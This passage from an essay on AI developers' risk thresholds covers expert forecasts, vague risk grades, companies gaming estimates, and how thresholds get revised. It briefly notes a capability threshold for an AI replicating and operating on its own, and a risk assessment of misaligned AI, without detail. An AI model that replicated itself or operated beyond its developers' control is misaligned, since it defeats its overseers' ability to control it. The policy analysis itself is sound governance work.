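A developer that accepted all these doubts could set its thresholds without estimating risk, but Koessler and colleagues argue that this creates its own problems. They observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause a catastrophe and paid less attention to how likely it was to do so. Neglecting likelihood can make a threshold too strict, for instance if attackers have no access to the model. It can also lead a company to unknowingly accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons.

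They also think a limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an alarming estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along. But they don't want the estimate alone to determine the threshold. If the capability is very beneficial, or the company has good reason to distrust the estimate, it might keep a threshold that appears too lenient. Exceeding a risk limit could also have milder consequences than a halt, such as further tests or a duty to inform the board or a regulator.

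This flexibility is sensible given how uncertain the estimates are, but a company that can set aside any estimate it distrusts will tend to distrust the inconvenient ones. It would help to require companies to publish an explanation whenever they depart from the threshold that their estimates imply.

### Disagreement and false precision

One objection is that experts disagree too much for their forecasts to guide anything, since a developer could choose whichever estimate suited it. Righetti's estimates imply 12,000 extra deaths a year, which reaches the $100 billion line attributed to OpenAI. The reviewers' medians imply 6,000, or about $50 billion, which falls short of it.

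When forecasters disagree like this, it is better to calculate a threshold from each forecaster's answers and publish the whole range than to leave the forecasts out. Any threshold implies some view of the risk, so omitting the forecasts would only hide the disagreement. If most forecasters' thresholds were below 25%, a developer that chose 40% would have to explain why. If the thresholds were spread evenly from 5% to 100%, readers would know that the forecasts gave little support to any particular one.

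Another objection is that a figure like 15% looks more exact than it is. Murray and colleagues reply that words such as "significantly" are worse, because nobody can show they were wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and no increase appears, researchers know they have to revise it. The argument is good when applied to cybercrime, which happens constantly, but weaker for events as rare as these epidemics.

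Vague grades are still hard to interpret. In August Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that these terms have no strict definition, so the conclusion depends partly on impressions. A reader can't tell whether the estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also describes its main claims with terms such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely".

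Bands that each cover a factor of ten are a possible compromise, and Murray and colleagues describe such a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues. With bands of 0.1% to 1% and 1% to 10%, the novice-trial curve crosses into the higher band at 37.5% success. Bands imply less precision, but a rise from 0.3% to 0.9% would count as no change, and most of the decisions in this example concern rises of about that size.

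### Gaming and the choice of experts

Limits on risk also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to use more varied and independent assessors. Companies could also ask different people to estimate different steps of an attack. This makes it harder for any one assessor to aim for a low total, although whoever combines the estimates still has some influence over it.

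A company can also change the threshold. Anthropic's first policy treated an AI's ability to replicate and operate on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In 2024 the company turned this into a checkpoint for further tests, because it no longer thought the level of capability it had first considered required those safeguards. In 2026 it revised its threshold for automated research in April and July, and its threshold for novel weapons in May. It says the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

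Such changes can be improvements, since a company should correct a threshold that turns out to be wrong. But thezvi expects developers to modify or ignore any threshold that a seemingly harmless model crosses, and to act on an obviously dangerous model that is technically below the threshold. In the first case, thezvi wants them to honour their commitments even when this seems pointless. Published forecasts would make it easier to distinguish a correction from an excuse. If a company raised its threshold from 15% to 30%, it would have to show that the estimated risk had fallen or admit that it was now willing to accept more risk.

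The forecasts would be less useful for this purpose if the company had chosen the forecasters. Anthropic developed its views on biological and chemical threats with help from Deloitte, SecureBio and an industry workshop. However good these sources are, outsiders can't tell whether other experts would have been more worried. Anthropic's policy does require external reviewers of its risk reports to have relevant expertise and incentives to be candid. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company selects the reviewers, subject to the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

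METR (2026) published such a review of the February report's section on automated research, followed by an updated version and an account of the differences. But the policy requires a full external review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report both covers models past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. The trust had not asked for a review by the time of the August report.

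A review by outsiders also differs from a forecast by outsiders, because reviewers respond to an argument the company has already made. An independent body could recruit the forecasters, pay them, and publish each person's answers anonymously. A regulator basing a threshold on such forecasts would have to pay forecasters enough, or ask for few enough hours, to avoid a response rate as low as the biology survey's.
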